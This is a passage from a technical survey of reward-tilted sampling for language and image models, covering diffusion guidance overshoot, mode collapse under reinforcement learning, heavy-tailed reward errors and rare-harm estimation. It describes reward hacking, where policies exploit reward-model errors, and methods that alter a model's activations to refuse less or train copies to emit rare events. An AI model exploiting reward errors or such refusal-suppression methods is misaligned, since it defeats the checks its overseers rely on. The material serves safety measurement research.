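On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training failed because the answers became far too short. Short texts tend to have higher probabilities, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The power distribution magnifies this difference. Power-SMC and best-of-N avoided the problem because they stayed far from the target.

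The same effect can turn a rare mode into the dominant one. Suppose the base model gives one fixed short reply 0.1% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over a million long solutions. With α = 4, the reply has a weight of 10⁻¹², while all the solutions together have about 10⁻¹⁸, so the reply makes up 99.9999% of the power distribution. If the reply is harmful, an exact sampler would return it almost every time, even without any reward model error.

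## Reward guidance in diffusion models

Pixels vary continuously, so a program can compute which small change to a half-finished image would raise its predicted reward. Reward guidance makes such a change at each denoising step. It needs no retraining and produces an image in a single run.

### The exact push and the usual estimate

Many recent image generators are flow models, a close relative of diffusion models that mixes noise and data linearly. The noisy vector at time t is x = (1 − t)·noise + t·X, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a clean image X). Let

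h_t(x) = the average of exp(r(X)/β) over the base model's clean images X, given x.

The function h_t is the value function from the first section, with a noisy image in place of a partial text. At time t, the noisy versions of q's images have density p_t(x) · h_t(x)/Z, where p_t is the base model's density. The score is the gradient of the log density, so q's score is the base score plus ∇ log h_t(x). A sampler that adds (1 − t)/t · ∇ log h_t(x) to the base model's velocity throughout the run therefore ends with an exact sample from q.

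Computing h_t exactly is infeasible for a large image model. The usual substitute, called the plug-in estimate, draws k clean images X₁…X_k given x and uses

∇ log [ (exp(r(X₁)/β) + … + exp(r(X_k)/β)) / k ].

With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the gradient of r(X₁)/β. The program pushes x in the direction that raises the reward of the one image it has predicted. Many methods replace the random draw with the average clean image given x, which the denoising network supplies directly.

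*Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimates from a few samples are generally biased because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. It proposes following the gradient of the average reward instead, which can be estimated from samples without bias. But the one-sample plug-in already follows that direction on average, so removing the bias this way does not bring the output closer to q.

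A network trained to predict h_t can have a small error in the value but a large error in its gradient, as *WEIRDO* (2026) points out. For example, an error of 0.01 · sin(1000x) in log h_t never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

### Overshooting inside a mode

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, June 2026) calculates the effect of the plug-in estimate when the base model is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic. The table applies the paper's formulas to a base model with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the reward −(x − 2.5)², and β = 1/3.

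| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model p | 0 | 0.71 | −6.75 |
| Tilted distribution q | 1.88 | 0.35 | −0.52 |
| One-sample plug-in | 3.07 | 0.16 | −0.35 |

The plug-in outputs cluster above the best possible value, 2.5. They have higher reward than q's outputs, but the base model produces a value above 3.07 only about seven times in a million. Guidance here overweights a narrow, extreme part of the mode and nearly drops the rest.

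This happens because x is still noisy early in the run, so many clean outputs are possible, and those near 2.5 dominate the exponential average. This makes log h_t less sensitive to x than the reward of a single predicted output is. If v_t is the variance of the clean output given x, the one-sample push is too strong by a factor of 1 + 2v_t/β. In the example, this factor is 4 at the start, 3 at t = 0.5 and 1.07 at t = 0.9.

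Dandapanthula and Boffi's remedy, reward damping, divides the push by this factor, which amounts to replacing β with β + 2v_t. In the example, this recovers q exactly and needs no extra computation. The formula for the variance is

v_t = s²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the base model. Real images don't follow a Gaussian with a single s, so the developer has to tune s by hand.

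The benefit of drawing more clean samples grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k samples instead of one moves each output by at most a constant times √(log k). Going from 8 samples to 1,000 multiplies that limit by only 1.8.

The paper calls this overshoot reward hacking, although the reward in this example is correct. The sampler moves further from the base model than the objective J allows. A learned reward can add a second error. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (2025) notes that reward models often overestimate the reward of samples far from their training data, and overshooting produces such samples. In its molecule experiments, uncorrected guidance produced inflated rewards and often unrealistic molecules.

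### Choosing between modes

Guidance also has to send the right share of runs to each mode, and the plug-in estimate can fail completely at this. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a base model with two equal modes, Gaussians of standard deviation 1 centred at −5 and 5. The reward is 1 for positive outputs and 0 for negative ones, and β = 0.2, so the right-hand mode has 99.3% of the mass under q.

This reward is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient at any predicted output is zero, and so is the plug-in push for every finite k. The sampler therefore draws from the base model. In the experiment, 50.2% of runs ended in the right-hand mode. The exact push is not zero, because moving x to the right makes a positive output more likely, which raises h_t.

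Running guidance n times and keeping the best result does choose between modes. The share of results in the right-hand mode rose to 74.0% for n = 2, 93.1% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8, close to the theoretical value of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so it gives the correct mode shares only when n is suitable. At β = 1, q would give the right-hand mode a 73% share, which best-of-2 roughly matches, while best-of-8 would still return that mode 99.6% of the time.

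The same reasoning applies to a rare mode. Suppose the right-hand mode has a base mass of 0.01% and a reward of 10, everything else has reward 0, and β = 1. Then the mode has 69% of the mass under q, but plug-in guidance leaves it at 0.01%.

A step reward is the worst case for a gradient-based method. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth reward that peaks at 3, guidance did send more runs to the right-hand mode. For linear rewards, the shifted score from the section on quadratic rewards gives the exact correction.

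### The checkerboard and FLUX.1

A smooth reward doesn't remove the problem when there are many modes. In the next experiment, the base model draws points uniformly from the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward is a smooth bump centred near the middle of the board, with β = 0.1. Rejection sampling is feasible here, so Dandapanthula and Boffi compared 5,000 outputs of each method with exact samples from q. Spread is the sum of the variances of the two coordinates. The best-of-n rows use one-sample guidance.

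| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact samples from q | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Plug-in, k = 1 | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Plug-in, k = 8 | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plain guidance leaves too many points in distant squares, so it underweights the high-reward modes. Best-of-4 overweights them. Adding damping brings both summary numbers back close to the target, but they can match it even when individual squares have the wrong mass. A developer working with real images also has no exact samples for choosing n and the damping.

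Dandapanthula and Boffi then tested FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how much brighter a circle in the top right corner was than the rest of the image. Plain guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder described in the prompt, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, plain guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue instead. These results look like the overshoot in the Gaussian example, but they are visual comparisons of four images per setting. Nobody can draw exact samples from q for FLUX.1, so the comparisons don't show how far either method was from q.

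In another FLUX.1 experiment, the prompt described a diner with a neon sign, and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table gives the average probability of "yes" over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.904 |
| Plug-in, k = 1 | 0.626 | 0.901 |
| Plug-in, k = 8 | 0.776 | 0.910 |
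| Damped | 0.826 | 0.914 |

Plain guidance seems to have lowered the score it was meant to raise, although with 20 images the margin of error is about 0.1. Readable signs appear less often in its images than they should. Selecting the best of 16 brings all four methods, including the one without guidance, to about the same level, so almost all of the gain comes from selection.

### Where the particles start

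If a run tends to stay near the mode it starts in, a better starting point should help. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies this for Sequential Monte Carlo on images. The particles are noisy images, which usually start as pure Gaussian noise and then move under guidance.

Let ε be the fraction of random starts that are good, meaning that their predicted clean image has high reward. Oh and colleagues prove that if the reward gap is large enough, the KL divergence from the ideal starting distribution to plain noise is at least roughly log(1/ε). By the exp(KL) rule, the number of particles needed grows roughly as 1/ε. If ε is 0.0001, a run with 40 particles includes a good start only 0.4% of the time. Because ε is an input to the theorem, the result doesn't show how rare good starts are in real image tasks.

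An earlier method, Ψ-Sampler, searches for good initial noise with a Markov chain that uses the reward of the predicted image. Oh and colleagues show examples in which such a chain gets stuck. When the task is to place several objects in given boxes, the chain settles on a layout with one object missing, because adding it would require a large change that the chain almost never accepts.

PATHS applies parallel tempering to the initial noise. It runs four chains, one with the reward at full strength and three with weaker rewards. Every five steps, it tries to swap the states of neighbouring chains, so the full-strength chain can adopt a better layout found by another chain.

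Oh and colleagues compared PATHS with Ψ-Sampler, with the best of four independent chains, and with TDS and DAS, two particle methods that start from plain noise. Every method ran on FLUX.1-schnell (a fast version of FLUX.1) with 1,000 reward evaluations. The table shows the counting error when the prompt specified a number of objects (lower is better) and how well objects filled their assigned boxes (higher is better).

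| Method | Count error, 25 or more objects | Count error, fewer than 25 | Box overlap, four objects | Box overlap, three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDS | 3.25 | 1.31 | 0.287 | 0.390 |
| DAS | 3.11 | 0.90 | 0.265 | 0.321 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 4.18 | 0.64 | 0.266 | 0.365 |
| Best of four chains | 2.46 | 0.76 | 0.273 | 0.411 |
| PATHS | 1.73 | 0.96 | 0.274 | 0.428 |

PATHS made its clearest gain in counting many objects, where it cut the error by 30% compared with the best of four chains. This suggests that the other methods missed good arrangements. But on the four-object layouts, where good starts should be rare, TDS had the best overlap despite starting from plain noise. PATHS did better there on separate measures of image quality and prompt match. The comparisons used only 20 images per method for the four-object layouts and 30 for each counting column. Oh and colleagues also chose the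 chains' reward strengths using the same tasks.

When the reward was a general aesthetic score, PATHS reached 6.98 and Ψ-Sampler 6.97. Oh and colleagues attribute the tiny difference to the fact that many kinds of image satisfy this reward, so there are few isolated modes to miss.

In a two-dimensional test with nine modes, one mode held nearly all of the tilted mass. PATHS found it consistently, while the other methods often missed it. But Oh and colleagues kept only the highest-reward sample from each run, so the test shows whether a method finds the best mode but gives little evidence about whether smaller modes get their correct shares.

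This kind of tempering is also less effective for very rare modes. Weakening the reward brings a chain closer to plain noise, where such a mode is rare by definition. In the example with base mass 0.0001 and reward 10, a chain at one eighth of the reward strength would spend only about 0.035% of its time in the mode, and PATHS runs each chain for 125 steps.

### Guidance away from harmful images

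Neither Dandapanthula and Boffi nor Oh and colleagues test harmful outputs, but some safety methods use the same kind of estimate. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) scores the expected final image for safety and uses the score to adjust the numerical representation of the prompt during generation. The mode-selection result suggests that this could fail if the safety score is equally bad throughout an unsafe mode, because the score's gradient there is zero and can't guide the sample out.

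Suppose a classifier correctly gives every image in such a mode a reward of −10 and all other images 0, with β = 1. The mode is about 22,000 times rarer in the tilted distribution, but plug-in guidance leaves its mass unchanged. If the classifier mistakenly gives the mode a reward of 10, the same failure helps by keeping guidance from making the mode more common. Real safety scores are rarely this flat, so the size of the effect is an open question.

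*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that existing safety guidance can leave some unsafe content in place or suppress so much that it damages harmless images. It attributes these faults to harmful and harmless meanings being entangled in the model's representations, so although they resemble underweighting and overshooting, they are not direct evidence of plug-in error.

The image experiments are also far too small to measure rare harms. Even 5,000 samples, the number used for the checkerboard, would miss a mode with probability 1 in 10,000 about 61% of the time. Checking finished images at least avoids the flat-gradient problem, because it needs only the classifier's score, not its gradient.

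## Reinforcement learning as an approximate sampler

Guidance, Markov chains and particle methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so they must repeat the extra computation for the tilt with every output. Reinforcement learning does the extra computation in advance, adjusting the weights until the model's own distribution is close to q. Each output then takes one ordinary run of the model. Statisticians call such a sampler amortised because the one large computation is spread over all later draws.

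### Training as variational inference

Let s be the distribution of the model in training, called the policy. The program samples texts from s, gives each the score r(x) − β log(s(x)/p(x)), and changes the weights to make texts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The average score is the objective J(s) from the first section, which falls short of its maximum by β · KL(s, q). Raising J therefore brings s closer to q and doesn't require computing Z.

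Korbak and colleagues identify this as variational inference, a standard method for distributions that are hard to sample. It searches a family of manageable distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to the target. Here, the family is the set of distributions the network can represent. They argue that matching the target explains the method's success better than maximising reward does. Reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. A method that minimises KL(q, s), and so isn't reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

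### What a dropped mode costs

Suppose s equals q except that it omits a mode of tilted mass m. Every other text is then 1/(1 − m) times as likely as under q, so

KL(s, q) = −ln(1 − m).

The loss is 0.001 nats for m = 0.001 and 0.85 nats for mode C, as in the first section. Even a policy that omits 99% of the target's mass loses only 4.6 nats.

A small drop in J is also hard to detect. With β = 0.1, omitting a mode of mass 0.001 lowers J by 0.0001. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, reducing the standard error of their average to 0.0001 takes about 100 million texts.

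Neither direction of KL detects both dropped modes and added ones. KL(q, s) reveals a dropped mode, as the first section noted, but it can stay small when s adds a new one. If s follows q 99% of the time and otherwise writes harmful texts that q never produces, KL(q, s) is only 0.01 nats, while KL(s, q) is infinite.

*ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of the divergence between the policy and the base model during training. Raising β sharply reduced KL(s, p), the penalty, but KL(p, s), which grows when the policy drops the base model's modes, fell much more slowly. A small penalty is therefore weak evidence that the policy has kept those modes.

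### Modes that training never samples

Reinforcement learning trains the policy only on texts that the policy generates. If a mode has a probability of one in ten million, a training run that samples a million texts has about a 90% chance of never sampling the mode. In that case, the mode's probability can change only indirectly, either because probabilities must sum to one or because updates on similar texts also affect it.

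Reinforcement learning can fail to fully suppress a harmful mode even when the reward model scores it correctly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* shows this with DistilGPT2, a small model, which completes the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs are so short, the paper can calculate the exact probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words. Two standard algorithms cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The paper's own method, which seeks out low-reward outputs, kept lowering it. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, so comparing averages would not have revealed the difference.

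If the reward model mistakenly scores a harmful mode at 10, training still can't reinforce that mode until the policy samples a text from it. Once that happens, training makes the mode more likely, so the policy samples it more often and training reinforces it further. Unlike best-of-N, repeated training steps have no fixed limit on how much more likely they can make a text.

### A target that is already narrow

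Models trained with reinforcement learning often give fewer kinds of answers than their base models. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it may be caused by the target distribution, the optimiser or the limits of the network.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the collapse often comes from the target distribution q itself, in which case a perfect optimiser would reproduce it. When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward have large effects on relative probability. At β = 0.01, a text that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes more likely relative to it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. When rewards are equal, q keeps the base model's proportions, so a correct solution that was a thousand times rarer than another remains so at every β.

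GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward, because better sampling can't broaden a narrow target distribution. Their method, MARA, rescales rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. This suits tasks with a reliable checker. With a fallible reward model, MARA would also give substantial probability to a rare harmful mode whose score is mistakenly high, even where the ordinary tilt would have kept that mode rare.

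### An optimiser that favours the common answer

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a different correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. Plain gradient ascent on the average reward raises each correct answer's logit (its log probability before rescaling) in proportion to how often the model gives that answer. The ratio between the two correct answers therefore grows from 3:1 to 8:1 at 90% accuracy and 24:1 at 99%. Under q, the ratio would be 3:1 at every β.

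Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards mode collapse. They argue that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. They propose dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Like MARA, this would raise the probability of a rare mode that was mistakenly given a high reward.

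d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the narrowing directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, consists of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a Python program. An automatic checker reports whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. Diversity is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. Since all correct answers earn the same reward, this probability is the same under q as under the base model.

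The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, running each combination five times. Average diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22. An exact tilt would not have caused this drop. Without a KL penalty, though, the objective values all correct answers equally, so it does not favour keeping the base model's proportions among them.

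Large commercial models were also narrow. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, answered 128 of the harder graph problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested only the finished models, so these figures don't show how much of the narrowing came from reinforcement learning.

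One remedy stores one correct example of every solution found so far and trains on each equally often. Compared with a standard algorithm, this nearly doubled the effective number of solutions for Qwen2.5-0.5B and raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90%. However, replaying stored examples can preserve only solutions the policy has already found.

A stronger KL penalty also preserved diversity but usually lowered accuracy. However, it did better than replay on the Python problems and on a planning task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is already capable but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

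### A network that can't represent the target

The best policy that a network can represent may look quite unlike q. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies this for rewards of 1 for valid texts and 0 for the rest. As β falls towards zero, q approaches the base model conditioned on validity. For two policies s and s′,

J(s′) − J(s) = (difference in validity) − β · (difference in KL from the base model).

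When β is small enough, any gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety. A network can easily learn to write the same valid text every time, but it may be unable to write all valid texts in the right proportions.

Dymetman's test case has texts of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A text is valid if its first and last tokens are equal, which holds for 9 of the 27 texts and for about 35% of the base model's output. The policy may choose the third token by looking only at the second, so it can't check the first. It can still write valid texts by repeating a token. The table shows where exact gradient ascent ends up:

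| 1/β | Most probable texts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), many others |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

The other six valid texts hold about 49% of the target distribution's probability when β is close to zero, but the trained policy assigns them almost none.

The limited model class, which Dymetman gives as the cause, explains only part of this effect. The restricted policy could produce 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions. Such a policy would be as valid as one that produces only 000 and closer to the base model, so its J would be higher at every β. The last step, from three texts to one, must therefore come from the optimiser. Dymetman also found that an unrestricted policy collapses when β is small, because the early pull towards validity leads it to a narrow solution. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially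 reduced this collapse.

Minimising the KL divergence in the other direction gives much better coverage. Let p* be the base model conditioned on validity. The best restricted policy by this measure has a KL(p*, s) of 1.0 nats, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed one, but only 39% of its outputs are valid. If "valid" means harmless, the other 61% are harmful. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes alternative divergences as a remedy for collapse in training on checkable problems, where a few wrong attempts do little harm. Minimising KL(p*, s) also requires samples from p*, or a good approximation to them, and getting those may be the original sampling problem again.

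### Unlimited reward for almost no KL

The penalty can also fail in the opposite direction by letting a policy move towards a rare mode that was mistakenly given an enormous reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of true quality and an error. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For any such reward, the paper proves that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

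The proof picks a high threshold t and moves a little probability to the texts that score above it. Suppose that under the base model P(r above t) = 1/t² for t of at least 1, which gives an average reward of 2. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this to 0.001 and otherwise keeps the base proportions has

KL(s, p) ≈ 0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02 nats,

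and its average reward is at least 0.001 · 1,000,000 = 1,000. Moving only a millionth of the probability to rewards above a billion also gives at least 1,000, for about 0.00003 nats.

True quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the outputs are distributed as before. But if the texts with huge rewards are harmful, harmful outputs have become a billion times as common.

The tilted distribution doesn't exist for this reward because exp(r/β) grows faster than 1/t² shrinks, which makes Z infinite at every β. J therefore has no maximum, and training with a KL penalty has no target distribution to approach.

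Light tails prevent this. If the reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ under the base model, a policy at KL divergence K from that model can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), which is 0.2σ when K is 0.02 nats. Korbak and colleagues cite training runs in which reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and describe this as unexplained. Exact tilts of a Gaussian reward would produce that pattern.

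The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only texts whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the reward are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected texts returns to that of the base model, because their high rewards come mostly from large errors.

### How likely this is in practice

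A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and can be heavy-tailed only over a limited range. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the rewards looked approximately Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards, and the best one scored about 1.9 above the average, with a log probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13 nats.

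This evidence is of little use for judging very rare modes. A sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss a mode with a probability of one in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Kwa and colleagues are unsure how often the catastrophe occurs. The policies in their proof are only one family of policies with high J, and they think training is more likely to increase both reward and KL without limit, which may improve true quality. They consider the danger greater when developers adjust β to keep the KL divergence fixed, because the policy can then gain reward by making its rare errors more extreme. An ordinary training run would also have trouble finding the policy in the example, since it would need to sample about a trillion texts from the base model to get one with a reward above a million.

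Kwa and colleagues also warn that light tails aren't enough to guarantee good outcomes. Their guarantee also assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which seems not to hold in practice. They suspect that dependent errors explain why too much optimisation lowered true quality in earlier experiments.

Bounding the reward rules out the unlimited case. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, a policy at 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 1. But clipping can introduce its own error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, an agent that trades shares would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped. Bounds also don't help with mode C, whose mistaken reward is already within the range.

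### Rényi regularisation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

D_α(s, p) = log( average over p of (s(x)/p(x))^α ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL(s, p) as α approaches 1. At higher orders, a large ratio s(x)/p(x) adds a lot to the divergence even if it affects few outputs. For the policy that moved 0.001 of its probability to rewards above a million, the divergence is 0.02 nats under KL and about 17 nats at α = 3.

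For a fixed limit on the divergence, the best policy is usually proportional to

p(x) · max(0, r(x) − λ)^(1/(α − 1)),

where the limit determines λ. The weight grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. At α = 2 it has the same form as the milder target that Huang and colleagues proposed for best-of-N. For the tail 1/t², the solution requires α above 2. With α = 3 and a limit of 0.02 nats, Hölder's inequality caps the average reward at about 2.6, compared with the base model's 2. Zhang and colleagues' own guarantee doesn't cover this tail, because it assumes that the probability of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0.

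The Rényi penalty restrains every rare mode, whether or not its reward is correct. A penalty strict enough to keep mode C rare when its reward of 10 is a mistake also keeps C rare when that reward is correct.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each reward to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off.

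In a second experiment, the policy could exploit a reward model with nonsensical token sequences, so the extreme rewards came from real weaknesses in that model. An independent reward model's score again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but flattened under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. Both experiments used β = 1, however. The Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than KL, so the same β imposes a stronger penalty, and KL with a larger β might have avoided part of the decline.

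## Estimating how often one prompt gives a harmful answer

A model trained with reinforcement learning may still have harmful modes that training never sampled, and its developer needs to know how often they come up. In the simplest case, the developer fixes one prompt and estimates the probability that an answer sampled from the model is harmful. Here p is the finished model, after safety training. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless.

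### The harm rate is a normalising constant

Conditioning p on the answer being harmful gives a tilted distribution q, whose reward is 0 on harmful answers and minus infinity on all others. The normalising constant Z of q is the harm rate, the probability that an answer drawn from p is harmful.

Estimating Z and sampling from q are closely related. Every harmful answer x has p(x)/q(x) = Z, so someone who could draw from q and compute q(x) would know the harm rate after one draw. Conversely, someone who could compute the harm rate for every partial answer would have the value function, and could use it to sample harmful answers token by token.

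The hardness results also apply to estimating Z, because even an estimate within a factor of two is enough to decide whether any harmful answer is possible, which is NP-hard in general.

### What plain sampling costs

If n draws contain no harmful answer, the rate Z is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Bounding it at one in a million therefore takes three million draws without a harmful answer. Measuring the rate takes many more, because the relative standard error is about 1/√(nZ). An error of 10% requires about 100 harmful answers, or 100 million draws at a rate of one in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion draws.

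Most safety tests draw one or a few answers per prompt, which can miss rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers from each of five small open models to each of 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B also answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after 1,000 draws per request.

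### Drawing from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of draws needed. They alter the model's internal activity during generation so that it refuses less often, and use this less safe version as the proposal s. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/s(x), and every other answer counts as 0. The average over all draws is an unbiased estimate of Z, provided the proposal can produce every harmful answer the original model can.

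A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they may differ from the ones the original model would write. Angell and colleagues therefore add two settings that keep the proposal close to the original. The first blends the two models' next-token probabilities. The second switches to the original model after a set number of tokens, and from then on the probabilities cancel and the weight stops changing.

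They use 10% of the requests to choose the settings that minimise an estimate of KL(q, s), the direction of KL divergence that penalises missed modes. But they compute this estimate from samples drawn from the same family of altered models, so a mode that none of those models reaches adds nothing to it.

The estimates from 1,000 draws per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain draws. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 with 500 draws. In these tests, a small model trained for StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

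They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. A larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged the answers. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two faults.

The comparison is weak at the lowest rates. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 plain draws contains one harmful answer on average, and 37% of such sets contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests where the plain estimate was zero. Even at an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, based on ten harmful answers in 10,000 draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

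The rate can also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about demeaning someone, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling can't check the first figure, which may be that low only because the draws missed the most likely harmful answers. The higher rates are more credible because plain sampling can detect them. In a test of 100 requests, 100 plain draws per wording from Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rephrasings. Estimating the average rate over random prompts is a different problem, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes as complementary to this one.

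### Training the proposal for rarer events

Choosing the settings this way requires some harmful answers, which are hard to get when the rate is very low. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often. Training uses a smooth proxy for the event, such as the average log probability of a particular word, so it can make progress before the event has occurred. A penalty on KL(s, p) keeps the copy close to the original. The penalty grows stronger when the importance weights become too uneven.

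To check estimates near one in a billion, Yang and colleagues mostly used the event that a given word, or piece of one, appears somewhere in the text. Computing a reference rate for this event takes much less computation than counting how often it occurs. At each position in a text sampled directly from the model, the program adds the model's probability of writing the word there for the first time. Every text then contributes to the estimate, even if the word never appears in it. About a million texts gave a reference rate of 4 in a billion, with a standard error of 0.74%.

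For words with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 draws for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method used about 950 times less compute. For 10-token texts from the larger Gemma-2, it needed about 1,400 draws, compared with 135 million for plain sampling.

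Training isn't worthwhile for more common events. For 10-token texts from GPT-2 Small, training took as long as making about 46,000 plain draws, which already give the same factor-of-ten accuracy for rates above roughly 1 in 15,000.

The event most like a real harm was a text that a simple word-counting classifier rated as profane. Yang and colleagues had to count occurrences of this event, so their reference probabilities went no lower than about 1 in 16,000. Real harms also rarely have a proxy as good as the log probability of the word itself.

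### Copying promising openings

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model. Like Sequential Monte Carlo, their method extends partial answers in parallel, but it regularly sorts them into groups. Each group is then given about the same number of partial answers, however improbable the group is, and its total weight is divided equally among them.

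Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with weight 0.01, and only two look likely to turn harmful. After the division, copies of those two fill 50 places, with weight 0.0004 each, and the harmless-looking group fills the other 50, with weight 0.0196 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it very noisy.

Liu and colleagues group partial answers by the model's internal representations early in generation and by the judge's score later. They tested this on toxic children's stories from TinyStories, where about a million plain draws gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 draws per run, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000 with the best grouping, compared with 2.9 for plain sampling. This makes the method about twice as efficient, but a single run is still typically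 off by more than the rate itself. Grouping by the judge's score alone did worse than plain sampling, as did Angell and colleagues' method, which had a standard deviation of 3.7.

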